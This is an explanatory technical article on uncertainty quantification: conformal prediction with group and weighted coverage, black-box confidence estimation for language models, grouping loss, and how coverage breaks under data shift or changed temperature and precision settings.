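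The result is almost the same for digital photographs, which are not truly continuous. If a photograph has probability p, it appears among n calibration examples with probability at most np, and the average set size is still at least 40 × (0.9 − np). With a thousand examples and a probability of one in a billion, this lower bound is almost exactly 36.

The result no longer applies if one of the conditions fails. When the same input occurs repeatedly, the user can calibrate on those cases alone. When the outcome depends linearly on the inputs and the errors are normally distributed with constant variance, the textbook regression interval has exact conditional coverage, but this guarantee depends on how well the linear model fits reality.

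Barber and colleagues considered a more modest goal: 90 percent coverage for every group that makes up at least 5 percent of patients, however the group is defined. The clinic could achieve this crudely by asking for 99.5 percent marginal coverage. The sets would then miss at most 0.5 percent of all patients, so even if every miss fell in one such group, the miss rate there would be at most 0.5/5, or 10 percent. With normally distributed errors, the intervals would be about 70 percent wider than at 90 percent coverage. A finite threshold would also require at least 199 calibration examples instead of nine.

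Barber and colleagues prove that, when inputs vary continuously, no method that provides this guarantee for every distribution can do meaningfully better. An operator worried about selection can still use the crude method and accept the wider sets. The protection weakens if an attacker concentrates on a smaller group. The miss rate can reach 50 percent in a group that makes up 1 percent of patients, and 100 percent in a group that makes up 0.5 percent or less.

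### Thresholds for groups

The clinic can do much better if it chooses in advance the groups it cares about, such as patients with old phones. A group like this can contain many patients, even though a single photograph may never occur twice. Vovk shows that the clinic can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, as long as the groups don't overlap. The rank argument then applies within each group.

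The drawback is that each group needs its own calibration examples. A 90 percent guarantee requires at least nine examples from the group, and with 99 the coverage typically varies by about three percentage points. Since one photograph in twenty comes from an old phone, the clinic has to label about 180 photographs to expect nine from old phones, and 1,980 to expect 99. If it divides its patients by two types of phone, four age bands, two sexes and six skin tones, there are 96 groups. Even if all were equally common, 99 examples of each would take 9,504 photographs.

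The groups can also depend on the true answer. To decide whether melanoma belongs in a patient's set, the method compares its score only with the scores of calibration patients who had melanoma. The sets then include melanoma for at least 90 percent of the patients who have it. Marginal coverage doesn't guarantee this. If 2 percent of patients have melanoma, the sets could miss all of them and still reach 90 percent coverage overall.

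Groups often overlap. An elderly man with an old phone belongs to three groups, and each may have a different threshold. The method of Barber and colleagues uses the largest threshold, with a small correction. This is safe but can make the sets much larger than necessary.

Gibbs and colleagues instead set the threshold to the sum of one number for each group the patient belongs to. They choose the numbers by quantile regression, which, with α = 0.1, penalizes a calibration score above the threshold nine times as heavily as one the same distance below it. At the best fit, slightly changing any group's number brings no improvement, so every group has about nine scores below the threshold for each one above it. The fit also includes the new case, with each candidate answer in turn, so that the new case is treated the same way as the calibration examples.

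With m groups, the resulting coverage for a group G satisfies

1 − α ≤ coverage for G ≤ 1 − α + m / ((n+1) × P(G)),

where P(G) is the group's share of all cases. The upper limit also requires that scores vary continuously. Suppose the clinic names 20 groups, the smallest of which makes up 5 percent of patients. To be sure that coverage in this group is at most 92 percent, so that the sets are not needlessly large, it needs 20/(0.05 × 0.02), or about 20,000 photographs. For a group that contains half of all patients, 2,000 would be enough. A randomized version of the method has exactly 90 percent coverage in every group at any sample size, but two patients with identical photographs may then get different sets.

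### Weighted coverage

The same method works for weights that vary gradually. The user chooses a class of weight functions f, and the sets satisfy

E[f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every f in the class, exactly in the randomized version and approximately otherwise. (The term 1{...} is 1 when the set contains the true answer and 0 when it doesn't.) A class that contains only constants gives marginal coverage, and one built from group indicators gives coverage for each group. Likelihood-ratio weighting, by comparison, corrects for one known shift.

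Gibbs and colleagues tested this on the crime data, predicting the rate of violent crime in a community from features such as income, age and racial make-up. They used 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing, and repeated the experiment with 200 random splits. Split conformal prediction reached 90 percent coverage only on average. Their method also reached it when they weighted communities by the share of each of four racial groups. Its coverage was too low for older communities and too high for richer ones, because they had required only approximate coverage there. The method also estimates such deviations, and its estimates were accurate at the two points they checked.

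The user has to know which weights matter. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that users usually don't, and it uses a general-purpose class of weights for corrupted images and wildlife photographs. In the clinic's case, a rival who selects patients by a feature the developer left out can therefore still lower coverage.

The guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues is an average over possible calibration sets, so it may not hold if the rival chooses its patients after probing the finished system. Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* addresses this problem for a faster version of the method that leaves the new case out of the fit. It proves that, with high probability over the calibration set, coverage is close to the target for all the weights in the class at once, whichever weights the rival picks afterwards. On CIFAR-100, a collection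 of small images in 100 classes, coverage from a single threshold varied considerably between ten random slices of the data, while both versions of the weighted method stayed near 90 percent. The faster version took about 1/8,000 of the time but fell slightly short of the target on average, and the shortfall can grow when there are many groups and little data.

Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference*, prove that some error of this kind is unavoidable. For any method that compares scores with a threshold, there are distributions for which the expected coverage error, once the calibration set is fixed, is at least a constant times

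√(d × α(1−α)/n).

Here d is the VC dimension of the weights, the largest number of inputs that they can divide into two classes in every possible way. For separate groups, d is the number of groups. With 20 equally common groups and 1,980 photographs, the square root is 0.03, the same three percentage points the clinic gets by calibrating each group on its own 99 examples. So in the worst case, pooling the data more cleverly improves on separate thresholds by at most a constant factor. Areces and colleagues also show that the estimator behind Gibbs and colleagues' method achieves this rate, and that adding a lower limit on the scores improves it only by a constant factor. Similar group guarantees exist for data that arrive in a stream.

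### Calibrating on similar cases

Much recent work assumes smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar distributions of errors. This rules out the world in which one particular photograph always means ringworm, and it lets a method give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. The method has to balance how many cases it uses against how similar they are, because a wide neighbourhood can include patients who are too different and a narrow one can contain too few cases to set a reliable threshold. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (Conrad, Isaev and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds for a method of this kind that hold for finite calibration sets. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) gives a guarantee at a single chosen input and needs regularity only near that input.

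These results make conditional coverage a realistic aim where errors plausibly change smoothly across inputs, as with many medical measurements. They are less reassuring against an attacker, who will look for inputs where the errors change abruptly. The clinic can't use its calibration data to rule out such inputs, since it may have no examples near them.

### What "90 percent" describes

Suppose the doctor receives the set "psoriasis, eczema or melanoma" with the label "90 percent coverage". She may take this as a 90 percent chance that her patient has one of the three conditions. Jessica Hullman, in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, found a similar interpretation in a *Nature Medicine* commentary. At the clinic this interpretation would be wrong for both types of patient, since coverage is 92.1 percent for those with newer phones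 and 50 percent for the rest.

Even when conditional coverage is perfect at 90 percent, a particular prediction set may not have a 90 percent chance of containing the right answer. Suppose a weighted coin flip gives each patient a set listing all 40 conditions 90 percent of the time and an empty set otherwise. Coverage is 90 percent for every patient, but a doctor who sees the set knows whether it contains the right condition. Split conformal prediction can also produce empty sets. If a condition needs a probability of at least 12 percent to enter the set, a photograph for which no condition reaches 12 percent gets an empty set. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) warns that one cannot state the probability that any specific prediction set contains the true class.

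Hullman also describes the opposite mistake, made by critics who dismiss conformal prediction because its simplest form guarantees only average coverage. A clinic that has calibrated separately for old phones can tell the doctor that, among patients with such phones, about 90 sets in 100 contain the true condition. This still isn't the probability for her patient, but it is a much better guide than an average taken almost entirely over people with newer phones.

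## Estimating uncertainty from outputs alone

The methods described so far need a score for every possible answer, such as the probability the skin model gives each of its 40 conditions. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many are available only through a service that returns the finished text. Suppose the online doctor describes a rash to such a model and it replies "This is probably psoriasis". She has no probabilities to calibrate and no fixed list of answers, so she has to measure confidence from the text itself.

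*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes more than thirty ways to estimate a model's uncertainty from its outputs alone. Most rely on the model's stated confidence, on how well its repeated answers agree, or on both.

### Stated confidence

The method that needs the fewest queries is to ask the model how confident it is, which takes only one. The doctor tells the model to reason step by step, give an answer and then state the probability that the answer is correct, and the reply ends with "Confidence: 90%". But the model generates that number in the same way as the rest of its text. Wang and Zhang warn that the number may reflect a learned style of communication, and that it can change with the wording of the request.

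The format of the request also matters. The doctor can ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, include "none of the above", and require the probabilities to add up to 100 percent. The result might be psoriasis 60, eczema 20, ringworm 5 and none of the above 15. The model then has to compare the answers, and it can assign some probability to all the listed conditions being wrong. Other methods let the model describe its confidence in words, then convert a phrase such as "I am not very sure" into a number, for example 0.3.

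### Agreement and semantic entropy

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called the temperature controls how much they vary. The doctor can send her question ten times and see how often the answers agree.

Answers with different wording often mean the same thing. Suppose all ten replies are worded differently, but seven mean psoriasis, two mean ringworm (one of them uses the medical name, tinea corporis) and one means eczema. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. A separate, smaller model judges whether one answer follows from another, and two answers belong to the same group if each follows from the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

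−Σ p_k × ln p_k.

For groups of 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each had a different meaning. Comparing the exact wording instead of the meaning also gives 2.30.

Semantic entropy is calculated for a question, not for a particular answer. If the doctor received the reply that meant eczema, the entropy would still be 0.80, even though nine of the ten samples contradict that reply. The share of samples that agree with an answer does distinguish the two cases, since it is 0.7 for psoriasis and 0.1 for eczema.

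With few samples, entropy is also a coarse measure. Five answers allow only seven combinations of group sizes, from all alike to all different, so many questions get the same entropy. Some methods avoid sharp groups by averaging over pairs of answers. One, Deg, is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 otherwise, the ten answers have a Deg of 1 − (49 + 4 + 1)/100, or 0.46. In practice the comparison model also gives values between 0 and 1, so answers that partly overlap count as partly similar.

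A long answer may mix true and false statements, and a single score can't show which are which. SelfCheckGPT therefore scores each sentence of a reply by how strongly other replies sampled from the same prompt contradict it. If ten sampled biographies of the same person agree on the profession but give different birth dates, the sentence with the birth date gets a higher contradiction score than the one with the profession.

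### Changed prompts and combined signals

A model may give the same answer each time the doctor repeats her question, but a different one when she rewords it. A method called SPUQ sends the model several rewordings and gives the most weight to those closest to the original. Suppose four rewordings have similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to the original question, and only the last produces a different answer. The confidence is the total similarity of the three that agree divided by the total for all four, (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8)/3.0, or about 0.87.

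SteerConf varies how cautious or confident the prompt tells the model to be. It multiplies the average stated confidence by the share of replies that give the most common answer and by a stability factor, which is lower when the stated confidences vary more. Suppose a model answers "psoriasis" to three such prompts, with stated confidences of 50, 70 and 90 percent. The average is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.163, so the stability factor is 1/(1 + 0.163/0.70), or 0.81. All three answers agree, so the final confidence is 0.70 × 0.81 × 1, or about 0.57. Since neither factor can exceed 1, this method can only lower the average stated confidence. That helps when the model is overconfident but can make a well-calibrated model's confidence too low.

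DiNCo compares the model's confidence in its answer with its confidence in the alternatives. Suppose a doctor asks about a rash, and the model gives psoriasis 90 percent but also gives eczema 80 percent and ringworm 70 percent when asked about them. If the rash has only one cause, these numbers can't all be right, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 2.4 to get 0.375 for psoriasis. It then averages this with the rate of agreement among samples. If seven of ten samples agree, the final confidence is about 0.54.

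Other methods compare the model's chains of reasoning or have several copies of the model debate the answer. Wang and Zhang found these methods relatively weak on open questions. In a debate, copies with a minority answer may switch to the majority answer even when it is wrong.

### How the methods compare

To judge a confidence score, researchers mark each answer right or wrong and usually compute the expected calibration error and the AUROC. If they sort N answers into bins by confidence and bin b contains n_b of them, the calibration error is

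Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|.

The AUROC is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.4. The right answer scores higher in four of the six pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Since only the order of the scores matters, researchers can compute the AUROC directly from semantic entropy. To compute a calibration error, they first have to convert the entropy into a probability, and the result depends partly on the conversion they choose.

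Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods on two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, on DeepSeek-V3.2 and on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Three of the question sets required free-form answers: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CoQA (questions within a conversation). The fourth, TruthfulQA, was multiple choice. They used 500 questions from each set and sampled five answers per question for methods that needed repeated answers. GPT-5.1 judged whether the free-form answers were correct. The averages for free-form answers include the following.

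| Method | Queries for the answers | AUROC (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 1 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Stated probabilities for several answers | 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| The same, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Deg | 6 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| SteerConf | several | 0.83 | 0.16 |

Asking the model for the probabilities of several answers in a single query worked about as well as semantic entropy, which used five samples and a separate final answer. Combining these probabilities with sampling worked better than either alone. No method was best on every dataset. SteerConf had the highest AUROC on HotpotQA, and DiNCo had the highest on CoQA. On multiple-choice questions, the best methods used the list of options. One of them, T3, has the model write an argument for every option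 before comparing them. It reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.69 for semantic entropy.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. Deg and a related measure did best overall, but the results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Developers therefore have good reason to test a method on their own task before relying on a published ranking.

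Some calibration errors were also far larger than the averages. The smaller Qwen3 model answered only 26 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.64. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 91 percent. GPT-5-mini had a calibration error of 0.01 on CoQA, where it was right 96 percent of the time. A model that always gave about 96 percent confidence would have a similarly low calibration error, and GPT-5-mini's AUROC was only 0.68. With SteerConf, its stated confidence became far too low, and its calibration error rose to 0.44 at almost the same accuracy. Wang and Zhang suspect that the model reacted too strongly to the most cautious prompt.

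### Calibration without labelled answers

Turning a score into a calibrated probability normally requires labelled answers. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) instead draw two answers to each calibration question and record only whether they agree. One comparison is weak evidence about a single question, but the average over many questions with similar scores is informative. If the two answers agree on 63 of 100 questions with scores near 0.8, the method replaces 0.8 with 0.63. After calibration, it needs only one answer to each new question.

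The original score can come from token probabilities. When a service doesn't provide them, an outside model turns the question and answer into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model learns to predict agreement from that list. This version uses five answers per question in training.

The method's guarantee concerns agreement, not correctness. Let C be the reported confidence, S the probability that another answer would agree, and Z a variable that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Then

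|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|.

The first term on the right is the calibration error for agreement, which on average shrinks towards zero as the number of calibration questions grows. The second is the gap between agreement and correctness, which adding more unlabelled questions does not reduce.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on two mathematics tasks and three question-answering tasks, in 36 combinations of model and task. The average calibration error was 0.27 for stated confidence, 0.20 for token probabilities and 0.08 for the black-box version of their method. The same kind of training with correct labels lowered the error to 0.05. Drawing 100 answers to every new question takes more compute than the black-box version and gave a similar calibration error of 0.09, but it ranked answers much better, with an AUROC of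 0.84 against 0.71.

They also calibrated on one set of questions and tested on another, such as mathematics problems from a different collection. For these tests they used a version that uses the model's internal state. This version had earlier performed almost identically to the black-box one.

| Calibration error | Mathematics, same source | Mathematics, new source | Question answering, same source | Question answering, new source |
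|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 |
| Token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities recalibrated by agreement | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Score learned from agreement | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| 100 answers to each new question | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

The errors of stated confidence and raw token probabilities hardly changed, because these methods use no calibration data. The learned score's error doubled in mathematics but stayed below theirs. Recalibrated token probabilities, the best of the low-compute methods on familiar question answering, became worse than the raw ones on new mathematics problems. In a separate test, the researchers calibrated on one group of languages and tested on another, such as Romance and non-Romance languages. The learned score had an error of 0.076, compared with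 0.175 for stated confidence and 0.135 for token probabilities.

### Prediction sets without token probabilities

Split conformal prediction can use any score, including one computed from sampled answers. An obvious choice is to estimate each answer's probability by how often it appears. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) calculate in *API Is Enough* that estimating this probability to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence takes 9,604 samples per question. But conformal prediction needs only a reasonable ordering of the answers, so a few dozen samples can be enough.

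With so few samples, many answers have the same frequency. Su and colleagues therefore use the score

−F + λ₁H − λ₂S,

where F is the answer's frequency, H is the entropy of all the sampled answers scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and S is the answer's similarity in meaning to the most frequent one. (They leave out S for the most frequent answer itself.) They choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂ on separate validation data. The threshold comes from the calibration questions in the usual way, and the prediction set contains every sampled answer that scores below it.

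On TriviaQA with Llama-2-13b and a permitted error rate of α = 0.2, these sets had 80.1 percent coverage and contained 2.19 answers on average, compared with 2.25 for standard conformal prediction with token probabilities. On the harder WebQuestions collection with α = 0.35, the method's sets averaged 5.33 answers, more than the 4.54 of the best method with token probabilities. At higher values of α, its sets were again the smallest.

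For open-ended answers, coverage means that the set contains at least one answer that matches the correct one, so it depends on the matching rule. If the correct answer is "ringworm" and the set contains "tinea corporis", comparing exact words records a miss, even though both terms name the same disease and would match if compared by meaning.

Coverage also depends on whether the model's samples include the correct answer. If the correct answer to a calibration question is missing from the samples, Su and colleagues give it an infinite score. Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the correct answer is missing for ten of the questions, the threshold is infinite. The prediction set would then have to include every possible answer, which is feasible for multiple-choice questions but not for open-ended ones. The method can return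 only answers it has sampled, so it can't reach 90 percent coverage if the samples contain the correct answer less than 90 percent of the time.

More sampling raises this ceiling. An answer that the model gives with 5 percent probability appears at least once in 30 samples about 79 percent of the time, and in 100 samples more than 99 percent of the time. But no amount of sampling produces an answer that the model never gives. The guarantee also requires the samples to come from the same model at the same temperature as during calibration.

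When the samples for a question disagree, the entropy term raises the scores of all its answers, so fewer of them enter the set. This makes the sets smaller, often without excluding a correct answer, because the samples for such questions often contain none. But it also means that a small set may indicate that the model is uncertain rather than confident. At α = 0.45 the sets for TriviaQA contained 0.66 answers on average, so at least a third of them must have been empty.

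### Errors that calibration hides

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a confidence of 80 percent. Exactly 80 percent of the answers are correct, and the rest all confuse minutes with hours. The calibration error is zero, but anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every mistake.

Suppose accepting a wrong answer causes a loss of 10 and having a person check an answer causes a loss of 3. If 20 percent of answers are wrong, accepting an answer causes an average loss of 2, which is less than the loss from checking, so a user who sees only the confidence accepts every answer. A user who knew the pattern would check only the answers that convert times. If these are the 20 percent that are wrong, the average loss falls to 0.6.

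This hidden variation is called grouping loss. For squared error, it is the variance of the true probability of being correct among answers with the same confidence, which here is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Recalibration can't remove it, because it changes every confidence of 0.8 to the same new value.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) estimates the grouping loss and the resulting harm to decisions. It builds on a method from *Beyond calibration* (2022), which Varoquaux explains in the slides *Uncertainty in the LLM era* (2025). A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to divide labelled examples into regions where the model is right more or less often than its confidence implies. Other labelled examples then show how accurate the model is in each region.

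In the time example, a user should accept an answer only if it has at least a 70 percent chance of being correct. The true chance for the conversions is zero. Accepting one causes a loss of 10 from the error, whereas checking it causes a loss of 3, so the avoidable loss is 7, or 10 × (0.7 − 0).

Melo and colleagues found substantial grouping loss when language models answered questions, though less in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. The regions can also show which groups of questions have misleading confidence scores. For example, Varoquaux reports that Mistral 7B's calibration on birth dates varies with the person's nationality. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that recalibrating separately in each region leads to better decisions on average than recalibrating once for all regions. But this requires labelled examples from every region, and it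 can't correct differences within a region.

The estimates also help decide which questions to pass on to a larger, more expensive model. Low confidence alone is a poor guide. In Varoquaux's example, a small model may have low confidence about both Einstein's birth date and the shirt Varoquaux is wearing, but a larger model can help only with the first. In tests with Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, passing on the questions with a high estimated avoidable loss gave higher accuracy at lower cost than competing methods.

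But long chains of models may not be worthwhile. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested such chains on five benchmarks with nine confidence scores and a pool of eight models. Using two models improved average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over choosing a single one. Allowing more than two brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the others. Longer chains helped on four of the five benchmarks when the score ranked answers well and reflected only the current model's errors. The gain disappeared when the score also reflected difficulties shared by all the models, which fits Varoquaux's example of the shirt.

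### Consistent errors

Suppose the patient's rash is a rare reaction to a drug, and the model always diagnoses psoriasis. All ten samples agree, so the semantic entropy is 0, and drawing more samples would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Rewording the question doesn't change the answer, and the stated confidence may well be high. The doctor would see the same outputs in an easy case that the model gets right, so no calculation on those outputs can tell the two cases apart.

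Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits this weakness, and their results suggest that it matters more for some tasks than others. Drawing 100 answers per question gave a calibration error of 0.037 in mathematics but 0.144 in question answering, compared with 0.064 for question answering when training used correct labels. With 100 samples, sampling chance can explain little of the larger error. Most of it probably comes from questions on which the models' answers agree with each other more often than they are right.

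Developers can use labelled examples to correct the average confidence. If 20 out of 100 unanimous answers turn out to be wrong, the developer can report 80 percent confidence for unanimous answers. The doctor still can't tell which answers are wrong, and 80 percent is correct only as long as the mix of questions stays the same. Ou and colleagues found that larger models tend to have lower uncertainty estimates, which is reassuring only to the extent that their accuracy rises as well.

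Another model's answer can provide information that repeated samples from one model can't. Wang and Zhang cite research in which comparing a model's answer with a second model's improved the confidence estimate, even when the second model was weaker. This works when the two models make different mistakes. If both have learned the same false statement from the same websites, they will agree on it, and the confidence estimate will be too high. An attacker who can make a model repeat a wrong answer can cause the same overconfidence.

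## How error bars fail when the data or the model's settings change

A developer who reports 80 percent confidence for unanimous answers assumes that future questions will resemble the calibration questions. The rank argument behind split conformal prediction depends on a similar assumption. If high nonconformity scores become more common after calibration, new scores will rank near the top too often, and coverage will fall.

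### What can change

A score at the skin clinic depends on the photograph, the true diagnosis and the model that turns the photograph into probabilities. A change in any of these can invalidate the rank argument.

| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of input occurs | The chance of each answer for a given input | More patients use old phones |
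| Label shift | How often each answer occurs | What inputs with a given answer look like | Melanoma becomes more common among the patients |
| Concept shift | The chance of each answer for a given input | How often each kind of input occurs | Many rashes that look like eczema now come from a new strain of ringworm |
| Inference-time model shift | The settings at which the model runs | The inputs, the answers and the relation between them | The provider runs the model at lower numerical precision |

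Covariate shift changes how often hard cases occur, as happened when the rival clinic sent the doctor more patients with old phones. If old phones produce about 5 percent of the calibration scores but 25 percent of new scores, coverage falls from 90 to 81.6 percent.

Label shift has a similar effect when some answers are harder than others. Suppose the sets contain the true condition for 60 percent of melanoma patients and 90.6 percent of the rest. If the share of patients with melanoma rises from 2 percent to 20 percent, coverage falls from 90 percent to 84.5 percent. The same shift makes calibrated probabilities wrong. By Bayes' rule, a photograph that used to indicate a 20 percent chance of melanoma now indicates a 75 percent chance, but the model's output is still 20 percent.

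Under concept shift, the correct diagnoses change, but the photographs and the model's outputs can stay the same. A rash that looks like eczema still gets a high probability for eczema, but the correct diagnosis is now often ringworm, which has a low probability and therefore a high score. Under inference-time model shift, the model computes different probabilities, so the same photograph with the same diagnosis gets a different score.

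These changes often occur together. The chest X-rays in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) came from sources that differed in their scanners, their patients and the frequency of disease.

### How far coverage can fall

Suppose the admissions officer's network predicts final grade averages, and its errors on 99 former students are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 grade point. The 90th smallest error is 0.9 on average, so the officer reports each prediction plus or minus 0.9. The university then changes its grading, and the errors become uniform between 0 and 1.5. Coverage falls from 90 percent to 0.9/1.5, or 60 percent. A third of the new errors exceed 1, so they are larger than all 99 calibration errors. The chance that a new error is the largest of the 100 rises from 1 percent to 34 percent.

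Coverage can't fall by more than the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. This is because coverage is itself the probability of an event, that the error is at most the threshold. Here the difference is largest for the event "the error is at most 1", which has probability 1 before the change and 2/3 after it, so the distance is 1/3. Coverage after the change must be at least 0.9 − 1/3, or about 0.567, and the actual value is 0.6.

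This simple bound assumes that all the calibration scores come from one distribution and that the new score is independent of them. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that needs neither assumption:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n+1).

dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all n+1 scores and the joint distribution after calibration case i and the new case are swapped. If the data are exchangeable, swapping them doesn't change this distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds. In the grading example every dᵢ is 1/3, so the bound is 0.9 − 0.33, or 0.57.

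The sum is useful when only part of the calibration data is out of date. If 66 of the 99 former students had already received grades under the new system, only the other 33 would add to the sum. Coverage could then fall by at most 0.33 × 1/3, or 11 percentage points.

The bound depends on the distribution of the scores, not of the raw data. Suppose applicants start typing their forms instead of writing them by hand. Anyone can tell the new forms from the old ones, so the distance between the old and new data distributions is 1, the largest possible value. But if the network's predictions don't depend on whether a form is typed or handwritten, the scores have the same distribution as before, and coverage doesn't change.

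Barber and colleagues also prove that if no scores are tied, coverage exceeds 1 − α by less than the same sum plus 1/(n+1). They point out that without further assumptions, one can't know in advance whether coverage will rise or fall. Coverage tends to fall if grades become noisier and to rise if they become easier to predict.

The loss is measured in percentage points, so it matters most when the permitted miss rate is small. Suppose the delivery robot's developer calibrates for a miss rate of 1 percent, and the score distribution then moves by a distance of only 0.05. The miss rate can rise to 6 percent, well above the 2 percent at which the robot should stop. The developer usually can't calculate this distance, because calculating the scores during deployment requires true answers that nobody has collected yet.

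### Losses on real data

Barber and colleagues measured coverage on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999. They used prices and demand to predict how much power flowed between two states, applying the original form of conformal prediction to a linear model. Average coverage was 85.2 percent, below the 90 percent target. Coverage was too low for a long stretch in the middle of the period, when the flow was noisier, and recovered later. When they shuffled the data, which makes it exchangeable, coverage was 89.9 percent, so the order of the data accounts for almost all of the shortfall.

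The researchers found a larger loss of coverage on the 2020 US presidential election. Forecasters on election night have results only from the counties that report first, which differ from the rest. To imitate this, the researchers used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 other counties. Coverage was 74.3 percent, so the intervals missed the true change about two and a half times as often as they should have.

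### Changes to the model's settings

A company that runs a language model may store its weights with fewer bits to save memory, or change the temperature, without retraining the model. Such changes can greatly affect a prediction set. Suppose a language model gives psoriasis a probability of 52 percent, eczema 27, melanoma 14 and ringworm 7 at a temperature of 1, and the clinic's set includes every answer with at least 12 percent. If each answer is a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100 percent. They become about 74, 20, 5 and 1, so melanoma drops out of the set, even though the order of the answers is the same and the model has received no new information about the patient.

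*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested this on eight language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The tests combined three levels of numerical precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2), for a total of 12 settings. The score was based on the probability of each candidate answer, and the target coverage was 90 percent.

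The four benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions, usually with ten options), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), DBpedia-14 (sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories) and MobileActions (choosing an action on a phone). In the main experiment, the models ran at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5. The researchers calibrated them either at that setting or at each of the other 11 settings. The table gives average coverage over the eight models, and the last column averages each model's lowest coverage.

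| Benchmark | Same setting | Average of the other 11 settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

On MMLU-Pro, the prediction sets missed the correct answer about half the time in the worst settings, although the questions and the trained models were the same. The lowest coverage for a single model was 0.443. Results were similar with two other nonconformity scores and at other target levels.

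Doula and Mühlhäuser also varied the setting the models ran in. With the temperature still at 0.5, averaging over all three levels of precision gave almost the same results on MMLU-Pro, with 0.648 for the average mismatch and 0.520 for the worst. With precision fixed at 4 bits, averaging over all four temperatures gave 0.842 and 0.719. Running at a low temperature therefore seems to be the most fragile case. These averages don't isolate the harm from changing precision, because the calibration settings still differed in both precision and temperature.

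Some mismatches raised coverage. On DBpedia-14, coverage for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.908 with matched calibration and averaged 0.946 with mismatched calibration. Doula and Mühlhäuser explain that the change in coverage depends on which way the scores move, but they offer no theory that predicts the direction.

The model's accuracy probably explains much of it. A lower temperature raises the probability of the leading answer and lowers the probabilities of unlikely ones. If a model is right well over 90 percent of the time, the threshold comes from a question whose leading answer is correct. Such answers score better at a lower temperature, so a threshold set at a higher temperature is too loose and coverage rises. On MMLU-Pro the models are often wrong, so the threshold comes from a question whose correct answer has a low probability. Lowering the temperature worsens the scores of such answers,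 so more of them miss the threshold and coverage falls.

The same accurate model failed badly in the opposite direction. Its worst-case coverage on DBpedia-14 averaged 0.220 over the four temperatures at which it ran. Coverage was 0.881 at a temperature of 0.5, so it must have been almost zero at the other three. A threshold set at a low temperature can be higher than any confidence score the model produces at a higher temperature.

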